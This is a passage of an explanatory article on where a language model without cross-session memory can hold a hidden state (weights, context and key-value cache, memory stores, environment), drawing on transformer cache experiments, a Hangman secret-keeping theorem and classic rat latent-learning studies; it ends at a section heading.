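# Where a hidden state can reside in a language model without memory between sessions

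## What a hidden state is, and four places a language model could keep one

A large language model is a program that produces text a small piece at a time, computing from the text so far how probable each possible next piece is. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude combine such a model with ordinary software. The context is all the text the model receives when it produces its next piece, and a session is one run of the model from an empty context until the software discards that context. In the simplest arrangement, the model has no memory between sessions, and each new session starts from the same numbers, which were set during training.

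An assistant without memory between sessions can still behave differently over a long conversation, or from one week to the next, in ways that the latest message does not explain. Psychologists see the same thing in animals. A hungry rat and a well-fed one respond differently to the same lever, and hunger is the name for what differs. Hunger is a hidden state, meaning a variable that an observer cannot see directly and that makes behaviour depend on more than the present input. A rat's body persists from one day to the next, so hunger always has a place to reside. A language model starts afresh each time, so there are only a few places where it could keep a hidden state.

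### Defining a state by its effect

The definition doesn't depend on what the state is made of. If two histories end in the same present input but the system's behaviour then follows different probability distributions, the system carries a state that differs between the two. *Pattern Discovery and Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) makes this idea exact for any process that unfolds in time. It puts two histories in the same group if and only if they give the same distribution of futures, and calls each group a causal state. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) extends the construction to systems that receive inputs and return outputs. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (2026) applies it to agents and their surroundings.

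The definition compares distributions because a language model's output is partly random, so two different replies to the same question don't prove that it has a hidden state. If an assistant declines a request in 30 of 100 runs after one conversation and 31 of 100 after another, that is no sign of a state, but a difference between 30 and 70 would be. The definition also refers to "futures", which cover more than the next output, so a test that stops at the first reply can miss a state. For example, a device that repeats each input two steps late gives the same next output after two histories that differ only in their last symbol, and the difference shows one step later.

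The general form has two lines:

y ~ p(y | x, s)

s′ = u(s, x, y)

Here x is the present input, y the output and s the state. In the first line, the system draws y at random from a distribution p that depends on both x and s (the vertical bar means "given"). In the second line, the update rule u takes the old state, the input and the output, and returns the new state s′, which will affect the next output. The rule includes y because a system's own output can change its state. For example, a chat assistant's earlier replies become part of the text it works from. In Shalizi and Crutchfield's theory of causal states, the update involves no chance, because the current state and the next observed value together determine the next state.

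Barnett and Crutchfield's Odd NOT Channel is about the smallest useful example. It takes in 0s and 1s, and its state is whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. The channel copies its input when the count is even and flips it when the count is odd. So after a 0, the first 1 comes out as 1 and a second 1 comes out as 0, because the first 1 changed the state. A memoryless channel cannot do this, because its output depends only on the current input.

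How hidden the state is depends on what the observer records. An observer who records only the channel's inputs may have to look back through an arbitrarily long run of ones to tell whether the count is odd or even. Barnett and Crutchfield point out that an observer who also records the outputs needs only the last input and output, because the count is odd exactly when both were 1.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) treated memory as a relation between a system and an observer, and warned against hunting for it as if it were an object. His example was a calculator with a magnetic tape. Ten minutes ago an operator did or did not close a switch, which magnetised the tape one way or the other, and the tape now determines whether the calculator prints a 1 or a 2. An observer who can see the tape can predict the output from the present alone, but one who cannot see it has to refer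 to what happened at the switch, and will insist that the calculator has memory.

That warning applies only to the need to mention the past, which varies with the observer. The magnetised tape is there whoever is observing. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Memory* adds that past events can influence future ones only if physical traces of them survive in the system. Such a trace has to be somewhere, and a state's carrier is the place that holds it between the event that sets it and the behaviour it affects.

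For a language model, the line between x and s depends on the observer's position. The earlier conversation belongs to s if x is only the user's latest message, but if x is the entire context, that conversation is part of the input and much of the apparent state disappears. Both descriptions are correct, so people who disagree about whether a chatbot "has state" may only have drawn this line in different places.

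### States and dispositions

A disposition is a fixed tendency to respond in a certain way to a certain input. For example, glass is brittle whether or not anyone has dropped it. In the formula, a disposition is part of p, the rule that turns inputs and states into outputs, while a state is the value of s, which changes in response to events.

A disposition and a state usually work together. Suppose an assistant asks for confirmation before deleting files, but only in conversations where the user has mentioned that the server is live. The tendency to react to that mention is a disposition, which comes from training and is the same in every session. The mention itself, in the earlier text, is the state. An observer who sees one cautious reply cannot tell whether the assistant is always cautious or something earlier in the conversation made it so.

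Machine-learning papers also use "hidden states" for the numbers a network computes between its input and its output, which are more clearly called activations. Older recurrent networks and some newer designs pass a vector of these numbers forward from token to token, so the two meanings are similar. In most current language models they are not, and a model can compute many activations without having a hidden state in the behavioural sense.

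### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each a number from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. It then processes these vectors with its weights, which are numbers set by training. A large model has many billions of weights.

Most current models are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every token position and adds its result to that vector. Engineers call this running sum the residual stream.

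In each layer, attention moves information between positions. The layer computes a query q, a key k and a value v from the vector at each position, and compares the query at the current position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. It converts the scores q·k/√d (where d is the length of the key vectors) into positive weights that add up to one, and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. A feed-forward network also transforms the vector at each position separately. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, review evidence that these feed-forward networks are responsible for much of a model's recall of facts.

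The model uses the vector at the last position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that the distribution a model has learned differs from the particular output that a decoding rule takes from it. The rule may always pick the most likely token, or it may sample, which means drawing one at random according to the probabilities. The software appends the chosen token to the context, and the process repeats.

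Because each position depends only on itself and earlier positions, its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. The software stores them in a key-value cache so that the model doesn't have to compute them again. The cache saves time but contains no information that the tokens and weights don't already determine.

None of this carries over to the next message by itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a memory-less function, f(p) → a, from a prompt p to an answer a. The surrounding code, which the paper calls the harness, creates the impression of a continuing conversation. It builds the prompt, calls tools and keeps track of what has happened. When a user types a second message, the harness sends the model the first message, the reply and the second message together. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells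 developers in its documentation to send the full conversation history with each request by default.

Under this arrangement, the earlier replies in a conversation need not come from the model, and Anthropic allows developers to supply synthetic ones. This is very useful to researchers, who can give a model a conversation that never happened or run the same last message after two different histories. The second experiment is close to a literal application of the definition of a state.

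### The four carriers

Zhang and colleagues define memory in a language model as a persistent state, written during training or use, that the system can later address and that affects its output. They describe each kind by where it resides, how long it lasts, how information gets in and out, and how much control people have over it. The four places where a language model could keep a hidden state differ in similar ways.

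| Carrier | What writes it | How long it lasts | Who can read it | How an experimenter can reset it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training, later fine-tuning, direct editing; normally nothing during use | Until the developer changes or replaces the model | Anyone with the weight files can inspect the numbers, but their meaning is hard to recover; everyone else sees only behaviour | Load a saved earlier version |
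| Context with key-value cache | The user, the harness, tool results and the model's own output | Until the session ends, or until software trims or summarises the text | The operator can read the text, the user often only part of it; reading the cache takes access to the running model | Start from an empty context, or replace chosen turns and recompute the cache |
| Scratchpad or memory store | The model, when it writes reasoning or notes; software that extracts and files them | A scratchpad often for one task or session; a store until someone deletes or overwrites it | The operator, and the user if the product displays it | Empty the store or restore an earlier copy |
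| Environment | The model's actions through tools, and also other people and programs | Until someone or something undoes the change | Anyone with access to the place, including other agents | Restore the files or start a fresh copy of the test environment; a sent email is beyond recall |

One carrier can pass its contents to another. A memory store affects behaviour mainly because software puts its contents back into the prompt, as *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) describes. The file is still the carrier of a note that sat in it overnight, even though the note affects behaviour through the context the next morning. *From Storage to Experience* (2026) models an agent as drawing its action from a distribution that depends on the instruction, the present observation and any memory retrieved for that observation. This is nearly p(y | x, s), except that only the retrieved part of the store can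 affect a given action. An observer may therefore see no effect from a note simply because the search did not find it.

Within a session, the context usually holds most of the state. According to *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026), agents usually append every action and its result to a growing text that serves as the state. That text normally holds far more than the state in Shalizi and Crutchfield's sense, since many differences in wording don't affect what happens next.

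Anything stored only in the context is lost when the context is discarded. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of coding agents that keep drafts, terminal state and working files outside the prompt so that they can resume after an interruption. In *Quine* (2026), a design that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, the context is lost when the process ends. Each process passes separate copies of small settings to any process it starts. The file system remains after all of these processes end, and any process with permission can access it.

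The first row of the table has exceptions. *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs such as Titans and TTT-E2E that update some of their parameters while in use. The model in *Delta N-gram* (2026) has an internal table of vectors for short token sequences, and the method writes corrections to rows of that table as new text arrives. Clearing the corrections restores the model's starting behaviour exactly, provided the comparison uses the same numerical implementation. The original lower-precision version does not match bit for bit, so someone who compared the cleared model with it could mistake the rounding difference for a leftover trace.

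*LiveMem* (2026) adds a fixed-size memory to the model with the update M(t+1) = U(M(t), X(t+1)), which computes the new memory from the old one and the incoming text. It counts such a component as memory only if the model can rely on it for decisions after the evidence has left the context completely. While the evidence is still in the context, the text itself could explain the behaviour.

### What "stateless" leaves out

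Lin uses "stateless" to mean only that the weights stay fixed during ordinary use. The context and any external store can still change. He is correcting both the belief that an assistant learns from every chat and the opposite belief that it produces each reply in isolation.

Software developers also use "stateless" in a different sense, for an interface that keeps nothing between requests. Anthropic's interface is stateless in this sense by default, but a trial feature called message threads lets the company's servers keep the conversation, so the developer sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request. Threads don't change the model's weights. An experimenter therefore can't conclude that two runs are independent just because the model is stateless, and needs to know what the whole deployed system keeps, and where.

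### An assistant that grows more cautious

Suppose an assistant maintains a company's database. On Monday it runs changes as soon as the user asks, and several of them fail. By Thursday it asks for confirmation first and proposes smaller steps, and the user concludes that the failures have made it cautious.

There may be no state here. Thursday's requests may have been riskier, or the user may have noticed a few chance variations. To test for a state, one would run the same request many times, with and without the earlier failures in the assistant's past, and compare how often it asks for confirmation. If the difference is real, each carrier would have to contain something different.

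The weights could hold the caution only if they had changed since Monday, for instance because the developer fine-tuned the model on records of failed jobs. The caution would then appear even in an empty session, and probably for other customers using the same version. Unchanged weights can still incline the model to act carefully when the text describes failures, but they contain no information about these particular failures.

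If the context holds the hidden state, it must still contain the error messages, the assistant's apologies, or a summary of them. That requires either one session that runs from Monday to Thursday or software that copies the old conversation into the new one.

A memory store could hold a hidden state in one line, such as an instruction to confirm every database change because earlier ones failed. Reflexion, an agent method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, is a precedent. Its harness prompts a model to reflect on its failures and keeps the reflections in long-term memory between calls.

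The environment might contain a half-finished change, a log full of errors, or a warning that the assistant left as a comment in the code. A new session with the original weights and no notes would encounter these when it opened the files, as would a different company's model. Several of these carriers may contribute to the caution at the same time, in which case resetting one would reduce it only partly or not at all. Finding out which carriers matter requires changing each one separately while keeping the request the same.

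## What the design of a transformer allows

The database assistant could keep its caution in the context only if some text about the failures was still there. This assumes that a conversation leaves nothing in the model except text, which is true of an ordinary transformer because of the order in which it computes things. The assumption fails when software edits the stored results of the computation, and it needs restating for some newer kinds of model.

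### From tokens to keys and values

Number the layers from 0 to L − 1, and let h(ℓ, p) be the residual vector at position p as it enters layer ℓ. Before the first layer, the software only looks up a vector for each token:

h(0, p) = E[x(p)]

Here x(p) is the token at position p, and E is the table of token vectors, which is part of the weights. At layer zero, then, the residual stream is the text in another notation. Each layer computes keys and values from it in three steps:

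n(p) = norm(h(ℓ, p))

k(p) = R(p) W_k n(p)

v(p) = W_v n(p)

The norm step rescales the vector to a standard size. W_k and W_v are matrices set during training. R(p) is a rotation whose angles depend only on the position p, and many current models use it to encode word order. The computation has no other inputs, so the key and value at a position are fixed functions of the residual vector there.

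The layer computes its queries in the same way. Attention and the feed-forward network then add their results to the residual vector, producing h(ℓ+1, p), which depends only on the vectors h(ℓ, 1) to h(ℓ, p) and on the weights. Since the vectors at layer 0 contain only the tokens, the vectors at every later layer depend only on the tokens and weights. The model computes its probabilities for the next token from the last of these vectors.

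So in a plain transformer the weights and the tokens determine the next-token distribution. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, set out this derivation and express the result as

I(K, V; x(t+1) | h) = 0

The cached keys K and values V give no information about the next token beyond what the residual vectors h at any one layer already give. If x is the entire context in the formula y ~ p(y | x, s), then s is empty within a session.

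### Running models without the cache

Qasim and colleagues tested this on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They recomputed every key and value from the residual stream, and in the layers with full attention, these matched the cached ones exactly. They then had each model generate 30 tokens twice with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. One run used the cache, and the other ran the whole text through the network again for every new token. The outputs matched on all six models, and the runs without the cache took 1.7 to 3.8 times as long.

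Another experiment replaced the residual vectors in a run on a prompt about the language of France with those from a prompt about the capital of Australia. The swap made the model answer "Canberra" at every layer tested, with exactly the same output probabilities as on the Australian prompt. The derivation implies this result, because the swap replaces all the input to the later layers. The probabilities would not have matched if some other path had carried information about France.

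The cache adds no information, but it is large. On Gemma 3-4B, a Google model with 34 layers, it takes 136 KB per token, while one residual vector takes 5 KB. A key in layer 20 depends on the vector that enters layer 20, so software that has saved only the layer-0 vectors must rerun the layers in between to recover it. The software doesn't need to save even the layer-0 vectors, because it can look each one up in a table using the token's number, which takes a few bytes.

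Gemma was also the exception in these tests. In 29 of its 34 layers, attention covers only a sliding window of recent tokens, and the cached keys use positions counted from the start of the window. The values still matched exactly, but the keys did not. Recomputing everything layer by layer without allowing for the window cut Gemma's score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of everyday situations, from 49.2% to 25.0%, about chance. But the model had produced identical text when the software ran the whole sequence from the start. The failure therefore seems to come from a shortcut that ignored the window rather than from any information in the cache that is missing from the text.

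The study did not test models above 4 billion parameters or models with mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through only part of the network. But the derivation doesn't depend on size, and it would still hold for expert layers that route each token based only on the residual vector.

### Determined by the text, but not readable from it

The tokens and weights determine every number in the cache, but the cache may still contain results that no reader of the transcript could see. Similarly, a large number determines its prime factors, but few people can see them by looking at it. For example, a model processing a long contract might work out that two clauses conflict, and the result might sit in the cached values for a full stop near the end without ever appearing in the output. Testing whether networks really keep such unwritten results requires measuring their activations.

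If they do, an operator can delete the cache, feed the same tokens through the same weights a year later, and get the result back. Deleting the result from a running session while keeping the text is therefore pointless, because the next computation over that text recreates it. An animal's memory can't be restored this way, since a full record of what a rat saw and did would not rebuild its brain.

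The user's transcript may also be incomplete. Many assistants write reasoning that the user never sees, and most products put a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) before the user's first message. These tokens are a hidden state for the user, though the operator can see them as ordinary input.

### Caches that no longer match the text

The derivation assumes that the model attends to all the cached entries that the preceding tokens would produce. Software often breaks this assumption to save memory or correct a fact, which can reveal what the cached entries held.

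In *MEMENTO* (2026), a model reasons in blocks and writes a short summary after each one. The software then prevents the model from attending to the original reasoning but keeps the summary's cache entries, which the model computed while the reasoning was still visible. *MEMENTO* compared this with a version that discarded the cache and recomputed it from the prompt and the summaries alone. Accuracy was 15 percentage points lower in the second version, although the words were the same. The original cache entries for the summary had carried information about the reasoning that the summary's words did not contain.

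In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) separated this effect from the effect of moving tokens to new positions. They adapted 600 cases in which one fact changes partway through the text. In one case, the text first names Mike Mignola, who is employed by Dark Horse Comics, as the creator of the character Abe Sapien. A later update names Andrew Stanton of Pixar as the creator instead. The question "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" then has a current answer, Pixar, and a historical one, Dark Horse Comics. They hid the old record of the creator, which is the first link to the historical answer. They then kept the later cache entries unchanged, recomputed them without the hidden record, or kept them and closed the gap in positions. The table gives the share of historical questions that each model answered correctly.

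| Model | Record hidden, later entries kept | Later entries recomputed | Later entries kept, gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% |

Closing the gap made almost no difference, while recomputing the later entries lowered scores by 20 to 41 points. So those entries contained the old relation, and the models used it. The old relation could also interfere with questions about the current facts, where recomputing raised Qwen3-32B's score from 84.2% to 95.7%. It is a hidden state by the strict definition, because two runs with the same accessible text and the same question gave different distributions of answers, depending on what the model had processed earlier.

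*KVEraser* (2026) reports that after someone deletes a span of text from a context, the cache entries before the span are still valid, but the deleted text has contaminated all the entries after it. *Memory as a cache* (2026) notes that masking entries in place does not produce the cache of a model that never read the text. To reset the context to that state, the software has to recompute everything after the deletion.

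Trimming can also do the opposite and stop text that is still on the user's screen from affecting the model. Qasim and colleagues tested five methods that discard cache entries or keep only recent ones. Even when these methods kept 384 entries of a 512-token context, only 6% to 28% of the tokens the model generated matched those it generated with the full cache. Token matching is a strict measure, since one early difference can change everything after it, but the methods clearly changed the model's behaviour.

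A cache can also come from a different model. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) inserts one model's cache directly into another when both have the same number of layers and the same key and value dimensions, as Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B do. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) uses a trained network to translate one model's cache and merge it with the other's. The combined systems had average accuracy 6.4% to 14.2% higher than the individual models, and about 3% to 5% higher than pairs that exchanged text. In such a system, the receiving model's output depends on the other model's weights and input as well as its own weights and transcript.

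### Recurrent and hybrid models

A transformer's full cache grows with every token. Recurrent models keep a state of fixed size instead, and update it as each token arrives:

S(t) = U(S(t−1), x(t))

In the simplest form of linear attention, for example, S is a matrix, and each update adds the product of the new value and key, S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t)k(t)ᵀ. The model reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a query. The matrix stays the same size whether the model has processed a thousand tokens or a million. Zhoubian and colleagues list Mamba and RWKV among the designs with this kind of state, and Jamba among the hybrids that combine it with ordinary attention. They say the main risks of such updates are loss of detail through compression and interference between stored items.

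The redundancy argument partly applies here. If S starts from the same value in every session and the update rule is fixed, the tokens still determine S, and an operator can rebuild it by running the text again. But the recurrent part of the model can't return to an earlier token to recover information that S has lost. Since S has a finite number of possible values, some different histories must end in the same S, and in a purely recurrent model nothing later can reveal which one occurred. This resembles how Shalizi and Crutchfield group histories into causal states, except that training determines which differences the model keeps, and the model may discard some that matter.

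A partial reset is also easy to get wrong in a hybrid model. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B, which combines attention with a recurrent component called Gated DeltaNet. Their mask hid an old record only from the full-attention layers, so the recurrent states kept whatever they had absorbed from it. In a task where the model needed the unit of measurement from the masked record, six of eight models gave fewer complete answers, while Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-70B still got all 60 right. Qwen's score isn't clear evidence that its recurrent state kept the unit, because Llama has no such state and each kind of quantity in the task had only one unit, which a model could have guessed.

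Designs that update some of their weights during use raise a separate problem, since an empty context doesn't reset them.

### A theorem about secrets

If the text determines everything in a plain transformer, a chatbot seems unable to keep a secret it has never written down. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) formalized this as a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, a host picks a word, and a player guesses letters until the word is complete or the player runs out of lives.

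They call an agent a public-only chat agent if its reply depends only on the public conversation so far, H(t−1), and the latest message, x(t):

y(t) ~ π(· | H(t−1), x(t))

In their task, the agent must privately choose a secret s from a set D at the start, and each reply must equal R(s, H(t−1), x(t)), where R is a fixed rule such as the rules of Hangman. An agent has hidden-state consistency if all its replies are the ones R gives for some fixed secret s in D. It has public underdetermination if, until the rules single out the secret, at least one other secret is still compatible with the conversation. They prove that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both properties.

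The proof uses a moment when two secrets are still possible. Suppose the board shows "_ _ z z", so the word could be "jazz" or "fuzz", and the player asks about the letter A. The right reply is yes if the secret is "jazz" and no if it is "fuzz". But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the agent draws its reply from the same distribution, which can't always give the right answer for both words. An agent that randomises between yes and no is sometimes wrong in both cases.

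The theorem covers reasoning models whenever the software discards their private reasoning after each turn. It doesn't cover an agent whose software keeps that reasoning or gives it a private notebook, and Baldelli and colleagues found that such agents usually did much better at Hangman.

### An agent that always answers for "jazz"

The following objection to the proof is original analysis and does not come from Baldelli and colleagues. An agent could play every game as if the secret were "jazz". It would need no private memory, since the rule could be part of its weights and its replies would depend only on the public conversation. Those replies would be consistent with one fixed secret throughout. The secret would also remain open, since at "_ _ z z" a player couldn't rule out "fuzz" or "buzz". This agent has both properties as written, so the theorem as written is false.

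The gap in the proof is in the step that compares two cases. That step requires a case in which the true secret is "fuzz", which doesn't exist for this agent. The proof shows that one public-only agent can't give the right replies for every secret that someone might assign to it, but the definition of consistency requires only some fixed secret.

A narrower theorem is still true. If the agent draws its secret at random at the start of each game and nothing in the conversation records the draw, its reply is independent of the secret, given the conversation. Suppose two equally likely secrets remain and require different replies, which the agent gives with probabilities q and q′. It is right with probability ½q + ½q′, which is at most one half because q + q′ can't exceed 1. If "privately choose" in the task's first requirement means a fresh random draw, this is probably the result Baldelli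 and colleagues had in mind.

The difference matters because a fixed secret is quite easy to have, even one that changes from game to game. An agent could pick its word by a rule that depends on the player's opening message, so a new greeting would give a new word. The user would see the word vary between games and stay the same within each one, and the weights and the text would fully determine it. In the terms used earlier, the jazz agent has a disposition, while this one also has a state, which the greeting carries.

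Real models are somewhat like the jazz agent. Baldelli and colleagues report that when they asked for the secret, the larger of OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models very often gave "planet" and the smaller one most often gave "python". They also accept that greedy decoding with a fixed prompt would always yield the same secret. That alone wouldn't make the model consistent during a game, because each guess changes the text. A model that would give "planet" at the start might later answer "no" when asked whether its word contains an A.

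Another public-only agent escapes detection by working out each reply from the list of words that still fit, without choosing a word in advance. If 30% of them contain an A, it says yes with probability 0.3, and it chooses the positions of the A's in the same way. When the player asks for the word, it draws one from those that remain. Every finished game is then consistent with some word, and over many games the conversations have exactly the same probabilities as those of an honest host who draws from the same list, so finished transcripts can't be used to tell the two apart. They differ only in a forked conversation, a test in which someone copies a game halfway through and continues the copies separately, because this agent may reveal a different word in each copy. The jazz agent passes this test, as the honest host does, so a pass is evidence of a stable secret but not of a fresh private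 draw.

### Where a random choice can persist

In ordinary use, sampling is the only random step in a plain transformer, and only the sampled token goes back into the network. When the model writes that it has thought of a word, its activations may give equal weight to "jazz" and "planet", but no random step has selected either word. A new random choice can persist only if the sampled tokens record it.

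The public text of a conversation may record part of a hidden state. Baldelli and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Google's Gemini 3 played a word-guessing game. In the first turn, the reasoning summary gave the secret word as GALAXY, and the public reply showed six blanks. When the player asked about the letter A in the next turn, the reasoning gave the word as JUNGLE. The software had dropped the first turn's reasoning, so the original word was lost, but the number of letters was kept because the blanks were in the public text.

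When the user challenged it, Gemini's reply included an offer to restart the game and print a hash of the word at the beginning. A hash is a short code that is easy to compute from a word and hard to turn back into one. Printing it would let the player check at the end that the word had not changed. But a player with a computer could hash every word in a dictionary and find the match, so the secret would no longer be open in the theorem's sense. The model would also have to test candidate words against the hash to recover its own word.

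The theorem also assumes that the cache matches the public text. If a server dropped the private reasoning but kept the cache entries of the reply that followed it, much as *MEMENTO* does with its summaries, those entries might still carry GALAXY. The agent would then have a private memory that appears in no text.

### Variation that is not state

Behaviour can change between two runs for reasons unrelated to what happened earlier in the conversation, most commonly because of sampling. An assistant that asks for confirmation 30% of the time, whatever has happened before, will ask three times in a row in about 3 of every 100 sets of three requests. A user who sees one of these sets may well think the assistant is growing more cautious. However, a sampled token becomes part of the context and can affect what follows, so two runs that began identically may end up in different states by chance.

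Greedy decoding removes the random draw but not all the variation. Computers store the numbers in a network with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the 16-bit format FP16, for example, (2048 + 1) + 1 gives 2048, because the format has no 2049 and rounds it down each time, while 2048 + (1 + 1) gives 2050. Servers usually process requests from several users in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one is picked, and the rest of the text then follows from a different token.

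Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found that even using the cache can have this effect. They ran three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems in FP16, with and without the cache. The texts differed in all 31,500 pairs of runs, including those with greedy decoding. In 32-bit precision, on 600 problems per model, the cache changed no tokens.

This need not contradict the identical outputs that Qasim and colleagues reported, because their proof of exact equality applies only when both computations use the same order of operations. They also used different hardware and generated only 30 tokens, rather than 128. The size of the rounding effect remains unclear. The main runs of Chodavarapu and Xu show very large differences between the two sets of probabilities, perhaps partly because they compare texts that have already diverged. In their 32-step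 comparison with 32-bit precision, the FP16 differences were about a hundred times smaller.

Changing the number format can have a similar effect. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. It proposes recomputing the last step in 32-bit precision when the leading tokens are nearly tied. This fix applied to 30 of 100 prompts and made the two formats agree on 22 of them.

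Rounding errors persist in the cache, so the cache on a real machine contains some information that the tokens and weights do not determine. This information reflects how the hardware did the arithmetic, and an observer cannot use it to learn whether the user was rude or a database change failed.

It can still mislead an experimenter. If someone runs all the conversations with earlier failures in the morning and all those without them at night, the server may be busier in one condition than in the other. The provider may also have replaced the model under the same product name, or edited the system prompt, without announcing it. Such a change can alter behaviour much more than rounding does, and it will look like learning to a user who returns after a week. Alternating the two conditions, with a fixed model version and a recorded system prompt, makes it unlikely that any of these causes will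 affect only one condition.

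## How animal experiments infer a state that cannot be seen

An operator can rebuild a language model's cache from the text, but nobody can rebuild a rat's memory from a record of its past. For most of the twentieth century, nobody could find a particular memory in a rat's brain either, so psychologists designed experiments to show from behaviour alone that an animal had kept something from its past. Arguments about hidden states still follow five of these designs.

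### Learning that does not show

In the first half of the twentieth century, most psychologists explained learning by connections between stimuli and responses. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* recounts that their favourite comparison was a telephone switchboard connecting signals from the senses to movements. Many also held that a connection grows stronger only when a reward follows the response. On that view, a rat that wanders through a maze and finds no food at the end should learn nothing about the route.

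Blodgett tested this in 1929 with three groups of rats that ran through a six-unit maze once a day. The control rats found food at the end of every run. The second group found none for the first six days and ate only in their home cages, about two hours after each run. From the seventh day they found food in the maze as well. The third group first found food there on the third day. In the second and third groups, errors (entries into blind alleys) didn't fall much while the maze contained no food, but they dropped steeply on the days right after the first meal there.

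Blodgett called this latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it. Tolman and Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it only from the eleventh day on. The third group soon did at least as well as the group that had always found food. A teaching sheet on the experiment is titled *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*, because the third group had learned more about the maze than their behaviour showed before they found food.

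The argument has three premises:

1. After their first meals in the maze, the switched rats improved much faster than the always-fed rats had after theirs.
2. The groups differed only in the earlier runs without food.
3. One or two meals are too few to teach the route.

The switched rats had therefore kept something from the earlier runs that their behaviour had not shown. The second premise is a little weaker than it looks, because Tolman and Honzik drew their three groups from two separate studies.

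A critic can argue that the early runs were rewarded. The experimenter took each rat out of the maze at the end, which the rat may well have liked, and Blodgett's rats ate soon afterwards. Such weak rewards could have built up a habit slowly. Clark Hull, a leading stimulus-response theorist, later predicted performance by multiplying habit strength by drive and by incentive, the pull of the expected reward. If habit strength is 0.8 and drive is 1, raising incentive from 0.1 to 1 raises performance from 0.08 to 0.8 with no new learning about the maze. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and objected to their claims that these experiments proved reward unnecessary and that behavioural theories couldn't explain them.

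But Hull's explanation also contains a hidden state, a habit that grew during the early runs and had little visible effect until the food appeared. Both sides therefore accepted that the rats had kept something but disagreed about what it was and whether a reward was needed to produce it.

### Whether the rats needed a map

Edward Tolman thought that a rat builds something like a map of the maze in its brain. *Place vs. Response Learning* quotes a former student who remembered Tolman saying in a lecture that theorists must at least insert an O, for organism, between S (stimulus) and R (response).

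Spence and Lippitt tested more directly what rats learn, using a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. The rats had eaten and drunk their fill before each day's runs, and their only reward was a return to a cage with other rats. Each made four runs a day for seven days, half to each side. Spence and Lippitt then made some rats hungry and the others thirsty. On the first test run, most of the hungry rats went left and most of the thirsty rats went right.

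Every rat had practised both turns equally often for the same mild reward, so a difference in habit strength can't explain the choice. The rats must have kept some record of which goal was on which side. That record could be as simple as two facts, food on the left and water on the right. A map would also contain directions and distances, which should let an animal work out a route it has never taken.

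Hull's theory also offered an explanation without a map. He supposed that an animal on its way to food makes slight eating movements, which produce sensations that can affect its next response. A hungry rat at the fork might make these movements more strongly when facing the arm where it had seen food.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish tested in 1946 whether rats would take a new route to food, using what psychologists now call the Sunburst maze. The rats first learned a winding path to the food. The experimenters then blocked it and opened 18 straight paths that fanned out from a central table, one of which led close to where the food had been. Of the 53 rats with a scored choice, 19 took that path. The experimenters didn't count the six leftmost paths, so between four and five rats would be expected to take it by chance.

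Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, collected 13 published studies with 47 experiments, including the original. The subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of the experiments. In 32% they preferred paths next to the one they had learned. The original maze also had a lamp behind the food, so the rats could have walked towards the light, although later studies rarely found that the light guided the choice. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that the maze on its own is a poor demonstration of map-based navigation.

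Latent learning is thus good evidence that rats retain information, but weak evidence about its form. Later readers may also have misread Tolman. Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that interpreting his article through later cognitive psychology badly distorts it.

### Faster relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus, who memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the nineteenth century, found that he could relearn a list he no longer remembered in less time than it had first taken. He called the difference savings. If T₁ is the number of trials needed the first time and T₂ the number needed later, then

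savings = (T₁ − T₂) / T₁

For example, someone who needed 20 trials at first and 5 the second time has savings of 75%.

Wagner and Thomas, in *Reward magnitude shifts*, found a similar effect in rats running down a straight alley. One group first ran for large food rewards and the other for small ones. Both groups then ran for small rewards until they performed equally. When both were then given large rewards, the rats that had started with large rewards adjusted faster.

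Here the inference is close to the formal definition of a state. By the end of the middle stage, the two groups ran equally well for the same reward. From then on they received the same treatment, yet their behaviour diverged, so something must have differed between them even when they ran equally well.

That difference need not have been a memory of the alley. Rats that had eaten large portions might have been heavier, or less wary of a big pile of food. To test this, a control group can eat the large portions somewhere else and only small ones in the alley. If the control rats adjust just as fast, the faster relearning comes from the food in general. If they don't, the rats that ate large portions in the alley have kept something about the alley and its reward. Without this control, faster relearning shows only that some effect of the earlier treatment survived.

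### Extinguished responses that return

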